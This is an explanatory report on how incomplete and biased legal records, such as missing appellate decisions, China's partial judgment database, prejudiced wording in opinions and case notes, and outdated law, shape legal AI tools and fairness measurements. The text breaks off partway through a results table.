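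Courts began leaving some opinions unpublished to save time. *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) traces the practice to a 1964 recommendation that courts publish only opinions of general value as precedent. Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, told Congress that an unpublished decision often took a few hours to prepare, while a published opinion took days, weeks or sometimes months. Under the rules of the Ninth Circuit, the largest federal appeals court, judges publish an opinion if, for example, it changes or clarifies the law, revives an overlooked rule, or raises an issue of unusual interest.

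Judges have the least reason to publish opinions that reject routine appeals under settled law. Published opinions are therefore unusual by design. They are useful to a lawyer who wants to know what the law is, and to a tool that explains it, but they are a poor guide to what normally happens.

Publication may also depend on who won and who was judging. Kagan and colleagues cite research suggesting that judges were more likely to publish asylum decisions when they ruled for the asylum seeker. A model trained on those opinions would make asylum appeals look more promising than they are. A study of labour cases found that publication did not favour employers or unions. In *The Problem of Data Bias*, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020) analysed more than 150,000 opinions from 1970 to 2010 and found that the kinds of case that led to published opinions varied with the party affiliations of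 the judges on the panel. In a model's training data, that pattern could look like a difference in how the judges decide cases.

### Decisions missing from the databases

In most of the twelve federal appeals courts that McAlister (2021) studied in *Missing Decisions*, at least 25% of merits decisions were missing from the commercial databases. McAlister compared the number of decisions the courts said they had issued with the number of entries in each database for the same dates. The count covered merits decisions, which resolve the substance of a case, and excluded procedural dismissals. Until recently, most scholars and the database companies themselves assumed that the databases held nearly every federal appeals decision, published or not.

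The courts reported 34,045 merits decisions in the year to September 2017. Westlaw had 24,446 entries and Lexis had 24,826. Coverage varied widely between courts:

| Court | Merits decisions reported | Most that Westlaw could hold | Most that Lexis could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | 904 | 56% | 55% |
| Fourth Circuit | 3,397 | 97% | 96% |
| Sixth Circuit | 3,616 | 51% | 54% |
| Eighth Circuit | 2,472 | 53% | 74% |
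| Ninth Circuit | 7,456 | 70% | 68% |
| All twelve circuits | 34,045 | 72% | 73% |

These percentages are upper limits, because some entries were duplicates or procedural orders. The gap also changes over time. In the following year, Lexis had more entries than the courts had merits decisions, mainly because it held far more from three of the busiest circuits. Westlaw remained about 22% short, and coverage of the First Circuit stayed poor in both.

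The free alternative, the federal government's collection of court opinions (then called FDsys), was less complete. It had 17,297 entries for 2017, about half the number of merits decisions, and none for 2018 from the Second Circuit, which covers New York. A charity that builds a tool from free government data could therefore start with fewer decisions than a company that sells research software to law firms.

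McAlister traced the gaps to the way courts label their decisions. The databases collect mainly from free court websites. The First Circuit posts decisions it labels "opinions" on its free site, but puts those it labels "judgments" on PACER, which charges ten cents a page and has no keyword search. Some of these judgments contain several pages of reasoning. In one, the court revived the claim of Antonio Jones, a prisoner who said an officer had pepper-sprayed him repeatedly while he sat on the ground in arm and leg restraints. The ruling arguably made new law in that circuit, but a lawyer who searched the databases for pepper-spray cases would not have found it.

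McAlister then read the First Circuit's missing decisions for 2017. Of 625 ordinary appeals the court decided on the merits, 253 were absent from the commercial services Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. People without lawyers had brought 49% of the missing appeals, compared with 32% of all cases the court closed that year. Criminal appeals made up 67% of the missing decisions, compared with 32% of all merits decisions. These differences are approximate because the comparison groups include some other types of proceeding, and McAlister cautions that the First Circuit may be exceptional. Even so, the differences suggest that the databases are most likely to lack the cases of people without lawyers, who are also the people most likely to need a free legal tool.

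These gaps affect search tools and prediction tools differently. The typical missing decision was only 140 words long, and a fifth cited no cases. Even so, McAlister judges that at least 70% arguably have some value as precedent, because they explain the law and apply it to particular facts. A search tool that lacks them can't show them to a lawyer with a similar case. About 90% of the missing decisions upheld the ruling below, so a prediction tool built without them can't accurately estimate how often appeals fail.

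Immigration appeals had even larger gaps. Kagan, Gill and Marouf sampled 1,646 immigration cases filed between 2009 and 2012 from the PACER records of eleven circuits, then searched Westlaw and Lexis for those that judges had decided on the merits or for lack of jurisdiction. Westlaw had almost none of the decisions, and Lexis lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, which hears more immigration cases than any other. These appeals are usually an immigrant's last chance in court to avoid deportation. PACER often restricted the decision itself to the parties, so it could not always fill the gap. The sample is old, and Lexis has since added many more Ninth Circuit entries, but the study shows that a whole category of case can be almost entirely missing from a database without its users noticing.

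In *Judicial Dark Matter*, Varsava, Livermore and colleagues searched reported court decisions for signs of missing ones. They analysed more than 350,000 federal appeals decisions from 2001 to 2017, in a public collection that Harvard Law School assembled. The collection contains 25,806 decisions from 2009, when the courts closed 61,024 cases. Many of the other cases ended on procedural grounds, so the difference overstates the number of missing rulings.

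Three judges normally decide a federal appeal. Varsava and colleagues calculated how often two women would sit together if a judge's sex affected neither who sat on a panel nor which decisions were reported. They expected 46,552 such cases and found 44,879. Since earlier studies found that courts assign judges almost at random, they think the most likely explanation is that panels with two women report fewer of their decisions. The evidence is indirect, and the shortfall is under 4%. Their two tests also disagreed about panels with two judges of colour, which were slightly rarer than expected in one and more common in the other. A model trained on these decisions would learn from a slightly different mix of judges from the one that sits, but that matters much less than the absence of whole classes of case.

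All of these American studies concern federal courts, but eviction cases begin, and usually end, in state trial courts, so the percentages can't be applied to evictions. Written rulings are probably much rarer in eviction cases, because trial judges with crowded eviction dockets have little time to write them and few landlords or tenants appeal.

### China's public record

China went further than most countries in putting judgments online. Since 2014 the Supreme People's Court has required courts at every level to upload their decisions to one website, China Judgments Online, which held more than 166 million judgments by July 2026. The prison-term model that divided researchers in 2019 was trained on Chinese criminal cases. Some Chinese court leaders also hope to use such records to build software that drafts parts of opinions or decides easy cases.

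The collection is huge but far from complete. In *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, Wu and Yang (2026) report that from 2013 to 2018 courts published about 68% of their criminal cases, 57% of their administrative cases (which often set a citizen against a government body), and 40% of their civil cases. Disputes between landlords and tenants are civil cases, most of which are missing.

China does not systematically publish case totals for individual courts, so researchers have to estimate them from case numbers. Each year, every division of a court numbers its cases in order. A division that has published case number 500 must therefore have received at least 500 cases. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same reasoning to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. In its standard form, the estimate is

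N = m + m/k − 1

where N is the total number of cases, m is the highest case number seen and k is the number of cases seen. The last part of the formula, m/k − 1, is the average number of missing cases before each published one. The formula adds one more gap of that size after the highest number, because the last published case is probably not the last case the division received.

Suppose a researcher finds 300 judgments from one division, and the highest case number among them is 500. The average gap is 500/300 − 1, or about 0.67. Adding this to the highest case number gives an estimated total of 500.67 cases, so about 60% of the division's cases (300/500.67) are public.

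The formula assumes that a case's number has no bearing on whether the court publishes it. If the division stopped uploading in October and then received another 100 cases, the true total would be 600 and only half would be public. The estimate would still be 60%, because the later cases would leave no gaps between the published numbers. Withholding every divorce would distort the estimate less, since divorces occur throughout the year and would leave gaps all along the sequence. The estimated number of missing cases would be roughly right, but it would not show that so many of them were divorces.

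Wu and Yang report a test of the method against real totals. The research team took these totals from the work reports of a random sample of 300 courts and from internal statistics for Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, which gave 110 figures for comparison. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases, which is accurate enough to show that most civil cases are missing. The published shares overstate how many cases are fully available, because the researchers counted a case as available even if the website gave only partial information about it.

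Courts had official reasons to withhold many of these cases. Liebman, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions*, explain that the 2013 rules exempted from posting state secrets, private matters, crimes by minors, most mediated disputes and anything a court considered "inappropriate" to post. Revised rules in 2016 added divorce and child custody. Disclosure also depended on local practice. In a study of more than a million documents from Henan, Liebman and colleagues found that courts differed widely in how much they disclosed in 2014, even after allowing for the level of the court, mediation rates, local income and population. In 2016 an average of 47% of decisions were still missing.

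The public share then fell sharply from 2021, as uploads declined while caseloads kept growing. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the website between 2020 and 2021. Some politically sensitive categories became harder to find, but the researchers who documented the deletions thought them somewhat haphazard. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024, though Wu and Yang can't yet tell whether the recovery extends to all regions and types of case. Developers who copied the website in different years could therefore get noticeably different pictures of the same courts.

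In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court also announced a judgment database that only court staff can use, along with a much smaller public collection of edited model cases. A tool for judges could draw on the internal database, while a tool for the public would have to rely on whatever remained online.

Researchers can still learn from an incomplete corpus if they ask the right question. Liebman and colleagues sorted 25,921 Henan administrative lawsuits by topic and then read a selection closely. Many turned out to be disputes between two private parties, one of whom wanted an official to intervene, although scholars had generally seen such lawsuits as citizens challenging the state. Even with cases missing, Liebman and colleagues could show that these disputes are common in the published record, but not exactly how common they are among all lawsuits, and they criticise other researchers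 for making claims of the latter kind.

### Small jurisdictions and languages

Within China, coastal provinces tend to publish more of their judgments than western regions. The record is often especially sparse in Xinjiang and Tibet, where many people speak Uyghur or Tibetan as their first language. A national average would not show that a tool built on this record would have the least information about courts in those regions.

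Differences in state size create a similar problem even where courts follow the same publication policy. If appeal courts in two states each publish 12% of their housing decisions, developers get 240 opinions a year from a state that decides 2,000 such cases and six from a state that decides 50. Those six may include nothing on whether a phone call counts as notice of broken heating. A general-purpose model is trained on much more law from the larger state, and might use it to answer a tenant in the smaller one.

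Countries that share a language with a larger neighbour face the same risk. If few people outside a country speak its language, a model has little other legal text in that language to learn from and may rely on foreign law in translation. A multilingual dataset helps only with the courts it covers. The Swiss collection described earlier contains judgments in three languages, but all come from the country's highest court, and most people's disputes end well before reaching it.

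### How a prediction goes wrong

Suppose landlords in the tenant's county file 1,000 eviction cases in a year (an invented figure). A company trains a prediction tool on the county's written rulings and offers it to tenants.

| How the case ends | Cases | Tenant wins | What a model could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant never responds | 450 | 0 | The landlord's complaint and a form |
| The two sides settle | 350 | No ruling | Usually nothing about the merits |
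| Judge rules aloud after a hearing | 170 | 25 | A one-line entry in the court's records |
| Judge writes a ruling after a hearing | 30 | 15 | The facts, the arguments and the reasons |

Tenants won 15 of the 30 cases with written rulings, so the tool puts this tenant's chance at 50%. But tenants won only 40 of all 200 hearings, or 20%. The judge wrote a ruling mainly when a tenant raised a serious legal question, and most of those tenants had a lawyer. This tenant has no lawyer and never complained in writing.

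The difference could cost her money. Say the landlord claims $3,000 in rent and offers to accept $2,000. If she has a 50% chance of owing nothing, a hearing would cost her $1,500 on average, so she turns the offer down. At 20%, the average cost is $2,400, and the offer is the better choice. Court costs and an eviction judgment on her record would make losing worse.

Even 20% may not be her real chance. If landlords in the county tend to settle with tenants who have photographs and written complaints, mostly weaker cases reach a hearing, and a tenant with good evidence would do better than 20%. The company could instead train the tool on the outcomes of all 1,000 cases, but tenants won only 40, so the tool would estimate her chance at 4%. That could discourage her from responding, even though 450 of those tenants lost because they did not respond.

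None of this would affect her deadline, which comes from a statute or court rule. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally calculate odds from a table of rulings, although it may have learned from such rulings which defences seem to work. Collecting more of the same material would not help the prediction tool. If the company trained it on 3,000 written rulings that judges had chosen to write for the same reasons, the estimate would still be about 50%, with a smaller margin of error.

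## Biased wording and outdated law in judgments and official files

Even a complete corpus would contain historical bias and law that no longer applies. Because researchers can't read millions of opinions, they look for prejudice by measuring which words tend to appear in similar contexts. They have found unfavourable associations with race or gender in most of the legal collections they have tested, but they are less sure how much of this comes from the judges.

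### The word-embedding association test

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the most common method, the word-embedding association test, in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Their version compares word embeddings instead of reaction times.

A word's list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from a fixed starting point. Words that writers use in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

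cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (|w| × |a|)

To get the top of the fraction, a researcher multiplies the two words' matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The test uses four lists of words. Two lists of target words, X and Y, stand for the groups under comparison, such as surnames common among white and Black Americans. Two lists of attribute words, A and B, stand for opposed qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word gets a score, which is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

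s(w) = mean cos(w, A) − mean cos(w, B)

The effect size, d, then compares the two groups:

d = (mean s for X − mean s for Y) / standard deviation of s across all target words

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. In *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) treat 0.5 in either direction as a medium effect.

For example, in the county whose judges spent decades disbelieving tenants of one ethnic group, Arden and Birch might be typical surnames in the majority, and Corlan and Dray in the group the judges disbelieved. One attribute list contains only the word "credible", with the vector (1, 0), and the other contains only "evasive", with the vector (0, 1). Real word vectors often have 300 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

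| Surname | Vector | Similarity to "credible" | Similarity to "evasive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Birch | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Corlan | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Dray | (8, 6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Arden's arrow has length 5, so its similarity to "credible" is 4/5. Dray's arrow is twice as long but points the same way, so the two names get the same score. The majority surnames average 0.44 and the others average 0. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.312, gives an effect size of 1.41.

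That gap looks large, but it may be due to chance. To check, a researcher shuffles the target words between the two groups and counts how often the gap is at least as big. Four names can be split into a first and a second pair in six ways. Two of these, the real grouping and the one that swaps Arden with Dray, produce a gap of this size, so the result would arise by chance one time in three. Real studies need much longer lists. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the test can confirm that a stereotype is present, but a low score can't prove that there is none, since the researcher may have picked the wrong words.

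### Race and gender in court opinions

*Racial bias in legal language* (Rice, Rhodes and Nteta, 2019) applied the method to more than a million appellate opinions from American state and federal courts. African American names were closer to unpleasant words, and European American names were closer to pleasant ones. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar, 2023) found the same result for nearly every region and period in a collection of more than six million cases from 1860 to 2009.

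Matthews and colleagues used an even larger corpus, with over 12 million opinions going back to 1650. Using Caliskan's original first names, they found an effect of 0.88 for race, compared with 1.41 in ordinary web text, so judges' prose is less biased on this measure. But first names are a poor way to measure bias in legal writing, because an opinion typically gives a person's full name once and then uses the surname. Matthews and colleagues therefore switched to surnames that belong overwhelmingly to one racial group in the 2010 census.

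They also replaced the general lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with two legal pairs. The first contrasted approving words, such as "faithful" and "honorable", with words judges use to dismiss an argument, such as "baseless" and "meritless". The second contrasted "granted" with "denied". Compared with European surnames, Hispanic surnames had a small negative association on the general lists but a large one on both legal pairs. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were strongly associated with pleasant words on the general lists but with disapproving words in the first legal pair. A developer who tested a legal corpus with only the general lists would have missed these strong negative associations.

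*Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024), the most careful study of gender, measures how strongly individual judges associate men with careers and women with family in their writing. The researchers took 380,000 published opinions of the federal appeals courts from 1890 to 2013 and trained separate word embeddings on each judge's majority opinions. In each judge's embeddings, they compared the direction from female words to male words with the direction from family words to career words. The more consistently a judge writes about men in terms of work and women in terms of family, the closer the cosine similarity between the two directions is to 1. Embeddings trained on little text are unreliable, so the researchers resampled each judge's sentences 25 times and kept the median score. Even so, only 139 of roughly 1,000 judges had written enough to include.

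Nearly all of the 139 judges had positive scores. Ash and colleagues checked the scores against other features of the judges' writing. Judges with higher scores wrote "he or she" less often. A law student who compared pairs of opinions that had both favoured women's rights tended to find less empathy for women in the higher-scoring judge's opinion.

The scores were also correlated with judges' decisions. A judge who scored one standard deviation higher than another was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights. The higher-scoring judge was also more likely to reverse female trial judges than male ones, by one percentage point, or about 5% of the average reversal rate. These effects are modest, and they became unreliable when Ash and colleagues added judges with less text. The stereotype was narrow, since across the whole corpus they found little sign that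 judges linked men with positive words and women with negative words.

In *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) looked beyond American case law and trained embeddings on legal documents and legislation from several countries. They found gender bias that varied by country. The next section covers their attempt to remove it.

Some American judges search the Corpus of Historical American English for examples of how people used a statute's words, to decide what those words ordinarily meant. Jennejohn, Nelson and Nunez (2021), in *Hidden Bias in Empirical Textualism*, found gender bias in that collection and pointed out that courts had not considered it. Usage in the collection also changes over time. Garg and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, found that "hysterical" was among the five words most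 associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" rose in the ranking. They warn that rankings of single words are noisy.

### Word lists, rare names and real facts

The main objection to the association test is that its scores depend heavily on the researcher's choice of words, as Matthews and colleagues' own results for gender show. In this table, a positive number means the male words were closer to the first, more favourable list.

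| Words standing for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Legal approval or disapproval | Granted or denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms, such as "man" and "woman" | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| First names from the 2017 test | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first column, changing the names reverses the answer. Only the last column is consistent, and its lists are questionable because the "granted" list includes "affirmed". When an appeals court affirms a judgment, the person who appealed has lost, so an association between men and "affirmed" might only reflect men losing a lot of criminal appeals. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Matthews and colleagues found the effect in every area of law except crime.

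Other researchers have found the same fragility in general text. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), which tried to reproduce an earlier critique of these methods, lists the choice of words, their order and their pairing as sources of instability. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and co-authors that the test systematically overestimates bias.

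Rare names cause a separate problem. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues ran the test on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Residents of areas with higher anti-Black scores also had more implicit racial bias, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones. Black names were rare in tweets from areas where few Black people lived, so they scored as more negative there.

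This could inflate the results for legal text too. Matthews and colleagues required most surnames to appear in at least 300 opinions, which removes the rarest names but doesn't make the groups equally common. It is also hard to know what a first-name test measures in older opinions, such as one from 1880. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that Black and white American children did not have distinctly different names before the 1970s.

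Even a reliable score might reflect facts about litigants rather than judges' attitudes. In criminal appeals, defendants' names appear near "murder" and "prison" however fair the judge is. If police arrest more people from one group, that group's names will appear near such words more often. Family cases involve many mothers, which also brings female words closer to family words.

There are good replies to this objection, though they work better for gender than for race. Appeals courts assign judges almost at random, so two judges in the same court in the same year should see a similar mix of litigants. Litigants' circumstances therefore can't easily explain why one judge's writing is more stereotyped than a colleague's, or why judges whose writing is more stereotyped vote differently. Sevim and colleagues' corpus also includes legislation, which has no litigants, although its maternity leave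 provisions and long-standing use of "he" for everyone could also create gender associations.

The facts in a judgment can themselves be products of racial prejudice. *Does Jamal Receive a Harsher Sentence Than James* examined whether prisoners' sentences varied with how stereotypically Black or white their first names were. After the researchers controlled for criminal record and many other factors, men whose names were one standard deviation above the average for Black stereotypicality had sentences 409 days longer than men whose names were one standard deviation below it. The sentence lengths in court records may therefore partly reflect defendants' names.

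In *An Annotation Schema for the Detection of Social Bias in Legal Text Corpora*, Gumusel, Malic and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on case law and found that the model distinguished between legally equivalent entities that differed only by race. They propose a scheme in which people read the text, then mark and classify each departure from legal equivalence. A judge who mentions that a tenant speaks little English may have a legal reason if the dispute is about whether she understood a notice, but probably has none if it is about a boiler. A reader can tell these cases apart, while an association score counts both. However, reading is slow, and Ash and colleagues' law student needed about half an hour per case.

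Together, the studies are strong evidence that American opinions contain racial associations a model could learn, but weaker evidence that the judges' own attitudes put them there. The source may not matter much to a tool's user. A tenant named Corlan is no better off if her surname's bad associations came from other people's arrests rather than from judges' attitudes.

### Case notes and other official files

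Administrative text has fewer checks than a judgment, which usually follows arguments from at least one side's lawyer and which the loser can often appeal. A caseworker or asylum officer decides what to ask, what to write down and how to phrase it, often to support a decision they are about to recommend. Most of the research on language tools concerns child protection. According to Just Tech's *biomedical surveillance in the child welfare system* (2025), at least 26 American jurisdictions have considered or used AI tools for child protection decisions.

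Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, describe how one agency in the Midwest tells its staff to write up family visits. Caseworkers must record the "quality of interaction", any concerns, and how receptive the parent is to communicating with the child's carer, all of which call for an opinion. If a mother misses a visit because her bus never came, one caseworker might write that the bus was cancelled and another that she "failed to attend". The notes go to the district attorney, the judge and the parents' lawyers. A lawyer can challenge a note in court, but the challenge normally goes into a different document, so a program that processes only the notes would miss it.

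In a follow-up, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) used software to sort 12,391 notes on 462 families into topics, then read examples of each. Much of the risk they found came from outside the family, including from the child-protection system itself. In one note, a mother's partner had kicked down her apartment door. The caseworker asked whether she could move, but the landlord had nothing free until September. A tool that searched the file for signs of danger would find the violence and could easily link it to the mother and miss that she needed another apartment. Saxena and colleagues also describe parents who were over-surveilled and had little say in decisions, and advise against feeding such notes to language tools.

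Replacing the notes with numerical ratings doesn't remove the caseworker's viewpoint. Guha (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, found that caseworkers' biases also enter structured risk scores, and that the scores often differ from the written notes in the same files. Caseworkers nationally have less than two years' experience on average, so many of these ratings come from beginners.

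Neither the risk scores nor the notes predict outcomes well. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tried to predict which children would return to their parents. Their best model based on risk scores alone was right 86.4% of the time because most children do return, but it identified only 16.7% of those who did not. A model based on the notes identified 35.7% of them, which is better than the 20% expected from random guessing but still misses most of them.

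For the largest study, *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) obtained 3.1 million notes that child-protection workers in one American county wrote between about 2010 and 2020. Notes about Black and white families did not differ consistently in length, but they differed in wording. Those about Black families used "whooped" where others used "spanked" and focused more on behaviour, punishment and basic needs, while those about white families focused more on drugs. Some of these differences reflect why people reported the families, and some come from the families' own speech, because caseworkers often repeat what people tell them without quotation marks.

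The researchers then added words from the notes to the county's existing tool, which estimates how likely the agency is to remove a child from home within two years. Overall, this did not widen racial gaps, though the researchers had expected that it might. Both versions flagged a larger share of Black children than white children as high risk, but the difference fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Field and colleagues conclude that worry about bias in this use may distract from other dangers, such as lost privacy, but they warn that a different model or set of cases could give a different result.

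Their detailed figures are less reassuring. Only 4,133 of the 14,417 test cases had any notes, and the model treated the presence of notes as a sign of risk. Among the cases with notes, it wrongly flagged 40% of the children whom the agency did not remove, up from 32% when it did not use the notes. The gap in this false-alarm rate between Black and white children grew from 2.7 to 6.2 percentage points. The model also missed fewer of the children whom the agency did remove, which is an improvement if those removals were justified. But removal is an official's decision, so a model trained to predict it can inherit label bias from the agency.

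The clearest harm came from a simpler tool, software that picks out people's names. Field and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf programs, and all four missed more names of Black clients than of white clients. In case notes, the popular program SpaCy found 73% of white clients' first names and 61% of Black clients'. The best program found 98% and 96%. When a court orders a child's removal at short notice, a caseworker might use such a program to search the file for an aunt or grandparent who could take the child in. If the program misses that relative's name, the child may go to strangers. Results were mixed for software that works out whom a word like "she" refers to, and the racial differences were small.

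The outcome of an asylum case can depend more on who decides it than on anything in the file. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A model trained on such decisions without the judges' names would have to predict the outcomes from the applicants' stories, and might learn to treat some true and ordinary detail as a sign of a weak claim.

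### Law that no longer applies

When a court overrules an old decision, the original opinion stays in the archive unchanged, and the overruling appears in a separate document, perhaps fifty years later. Commercial legal databases attach warnings to overruled cases, but a developer who downloads only the text of the opinions will not get the warnings.

The law on the tenant's heating has changed in this way. Under the traditional common-law rule, a tenant owed rent even if the landlord let the building fall apart. In 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Javins v. First National Realty* that the duty to pay rent depends on the landlord keeping the home habitable, and most states now have some version of that rule. A corpus of American opinions still includes generations of rulings that state the old rule as law. A model trained on them could generate an answer that the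 broken heating is no defence, with citations to real cases.

Repealed statutes also remain in legal text collections, because judges quote the version in force at the time of the dispute. Developers can't simply delete these passages, because the old version may still govern events that happened before the repeal. Similarly, a decision that is wrong on one point after a change in the law may still be good authority on another. A tool needs a record of which rule applied where and between which dates, which is rarely found in the text of a single opinion.

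Slavery-era cases are harder to deal with because many are not technically outdated. Before 1865, American courts decided many disputes over the sale, hire, mortgage and inheritance of enslaved people. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, but it did not overturn the general rules of contract and property that judges had stated in those cases, such as rules about warranties and wills. The legal historian Justin Simard showed in *Citing Slavery* (2020) that American judges and lawyers still cite these cases as good law, usually without mentioning that the property in dispute was a person. The Bluebook, the standard American citation guide, now tells lawyers to add a note when a case involved an enslaved person. A filter that removed only overruled decisions would leave many of these cases in.

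Matthews and colleagues tested whether discarding opinions from before a certain year would remove the bias. They retrained their embeddings on seven smaller collections, all ending in 2020. The starting dates included 1865 (after the Civil War), 1954 (the year the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools) and 2000. African American and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative associations on the legal lists in every version. Dropping older opinions slightly reduced the association with disapproving words but barely changed the one with "denied". For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the association with "denied" was strongest in the collection that began in 2000.

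A cutoff date would remove some obsolete law, but it would also remove current law. A corpus that began in 2000 would contain fewer opinions requiring tenants to pay rent for unheated apartments, but it would not include *Javins*.

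## Whether biased text produces biased answers

Prejudice in a corpus harms someone only if it changes what a tool produces. The tenant's chatbot may have learned from opinions that place surnames like hers near "meritless", but that association does her no harm if the chatbot gives her the same deadline and defences as anyone else. In Field and colleagues' child-protection study, for example, racial differences in the wording of case notes did not widen a risk tool's overall racial gap.

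Researchers look for bias in the outputs, usually with counterfactual tests. They have found many small differences in treatment, a few large ones and some null results, but they can rarely show that legal text caused the differences.

### Tracing an answer to its source

To prove that court opinions caused a biased answer, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the opinions and once without, and compare the results. That would be extremely expensive for a large chatbot, and outsiders seldom know exactly what text a developer used. A counterfactual test is cheaper, but it can't show which text the bias came from. If a researcher changes "he" to "she" and the model proposes a longer prison sentence, the defendant's sex affected the answer, but the model could have learned the association from judgments, newspapers, crime fiction or anything else in its pretraining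 data.

Later training can weaken, reverse or add to what a model learned in pretraining. Developers often build a reward model, which scores possible answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against African American Language in reward models, so training meant to improve answers may introduce new bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg had 19 models rate short texts. Eighteen rated a text as more aggressive if it contained a name associated with Black people. But when the models rated how employable someone was, they tended to favour minority names, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for bias in later training.

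A model's stated reasons don't reliably reveal the cause either. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven models on judicial and contract questions. When the models had to name the governing statute or precedent, they got it right in at least two-thirds of replies. The researchers then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. On one benchmark, the models changed their verdicts in at most 21.7% of cases. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, they did so in 30% to 76.7%, depending on the model. A chatbot that cites an eviction statute may have based its conclusion on something else in the tenant's message.

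The effects of gaps in a corpus are easier to trace than those of prejudice. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on two data protection laws. The models answered 89% to 93% of questions correctly on the European Union's law but only 29% to 46% on Saudi Arabia's, where they also invented citations far more often. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference, so weak Arabic can't explain the lower scores. The most likely cause is that the models were trained on much less text about the Saudi law, though that is an inference from their answers.

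### Accuracy for different groups in four courts

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers mostly trained small models on one court's cases and checked whether they worked equally well for everyone. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, did this for four courts or court systems:

| Cases | What the model predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, about 11,000 | Which rights a state had violated | Region of the accused state; applicant's age and gender |
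| US Supreme Court, 9,262 | The topic of the opinion | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, over 85,000 | Whether the request would succeed | Language, region and area of law |
| Chinese criminal courts, about 100,000 | How long the prison term was, in six bands | Defendant's gender; region of the court |

They scored the model from 0 to 100 on each group of cases, giving rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. Some gaps between groups were wide, such as the 21.5 points between human rights cases against Central and Eastern European states (70.2) and those against other states (48.7), although another table in the paper implies that this gap was about 17 points.

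The group with the fewest training cases had the worst score in only four of the ten comparisons. Women made up only 8% of the defendants in the Chinese training cases, but the model scored almost the same for women and men. Public law had more Swiss training cases than any other area of law but the lowest score. These results suggest that adding cases from an under-represented group, the obvious remedy for selection bias, won't always make a tool more accurate for that group.

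Equal accuracy is also different from equal treatment. In three of the four datasets, the "correct" answer is whatever the judges decided, so a model that perfectly copied prejudiced judges would be equally accurate for every group. Chalkidis and colleagues measured accuracy because they thought biased word associations might never affect how anyone is treated. Measuring accuracy can show that a tool serves some people poorly, but it can miss historical bias entirely.

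They then tried several training methods meant to protect the worst-served group. One of them, Group DRO, keeps a weight for each group and updates it as training proceeds:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(group's error)

If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 1 and 0.5, their new weights are about 62% and 38%, so the next adjustment to the model mostly benefits the group with the larger error. Another method, adversarial removal, trains a second model to predict a person's group from the main model's internal representation of the case. Training penalizes the main model whenever that prediction is correct, so the main model learns to discard information that reveals the group.

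Each cell in this table gives the result of ordinary training first and the result of the special method second. The spread is the standard deviation of the groups' scores.

| Groups | Method | Lowest group score | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases by language | Group DRO | 65.0 → 69.9 | 67.8 → 70.5 | 2.1 → 0.6 |
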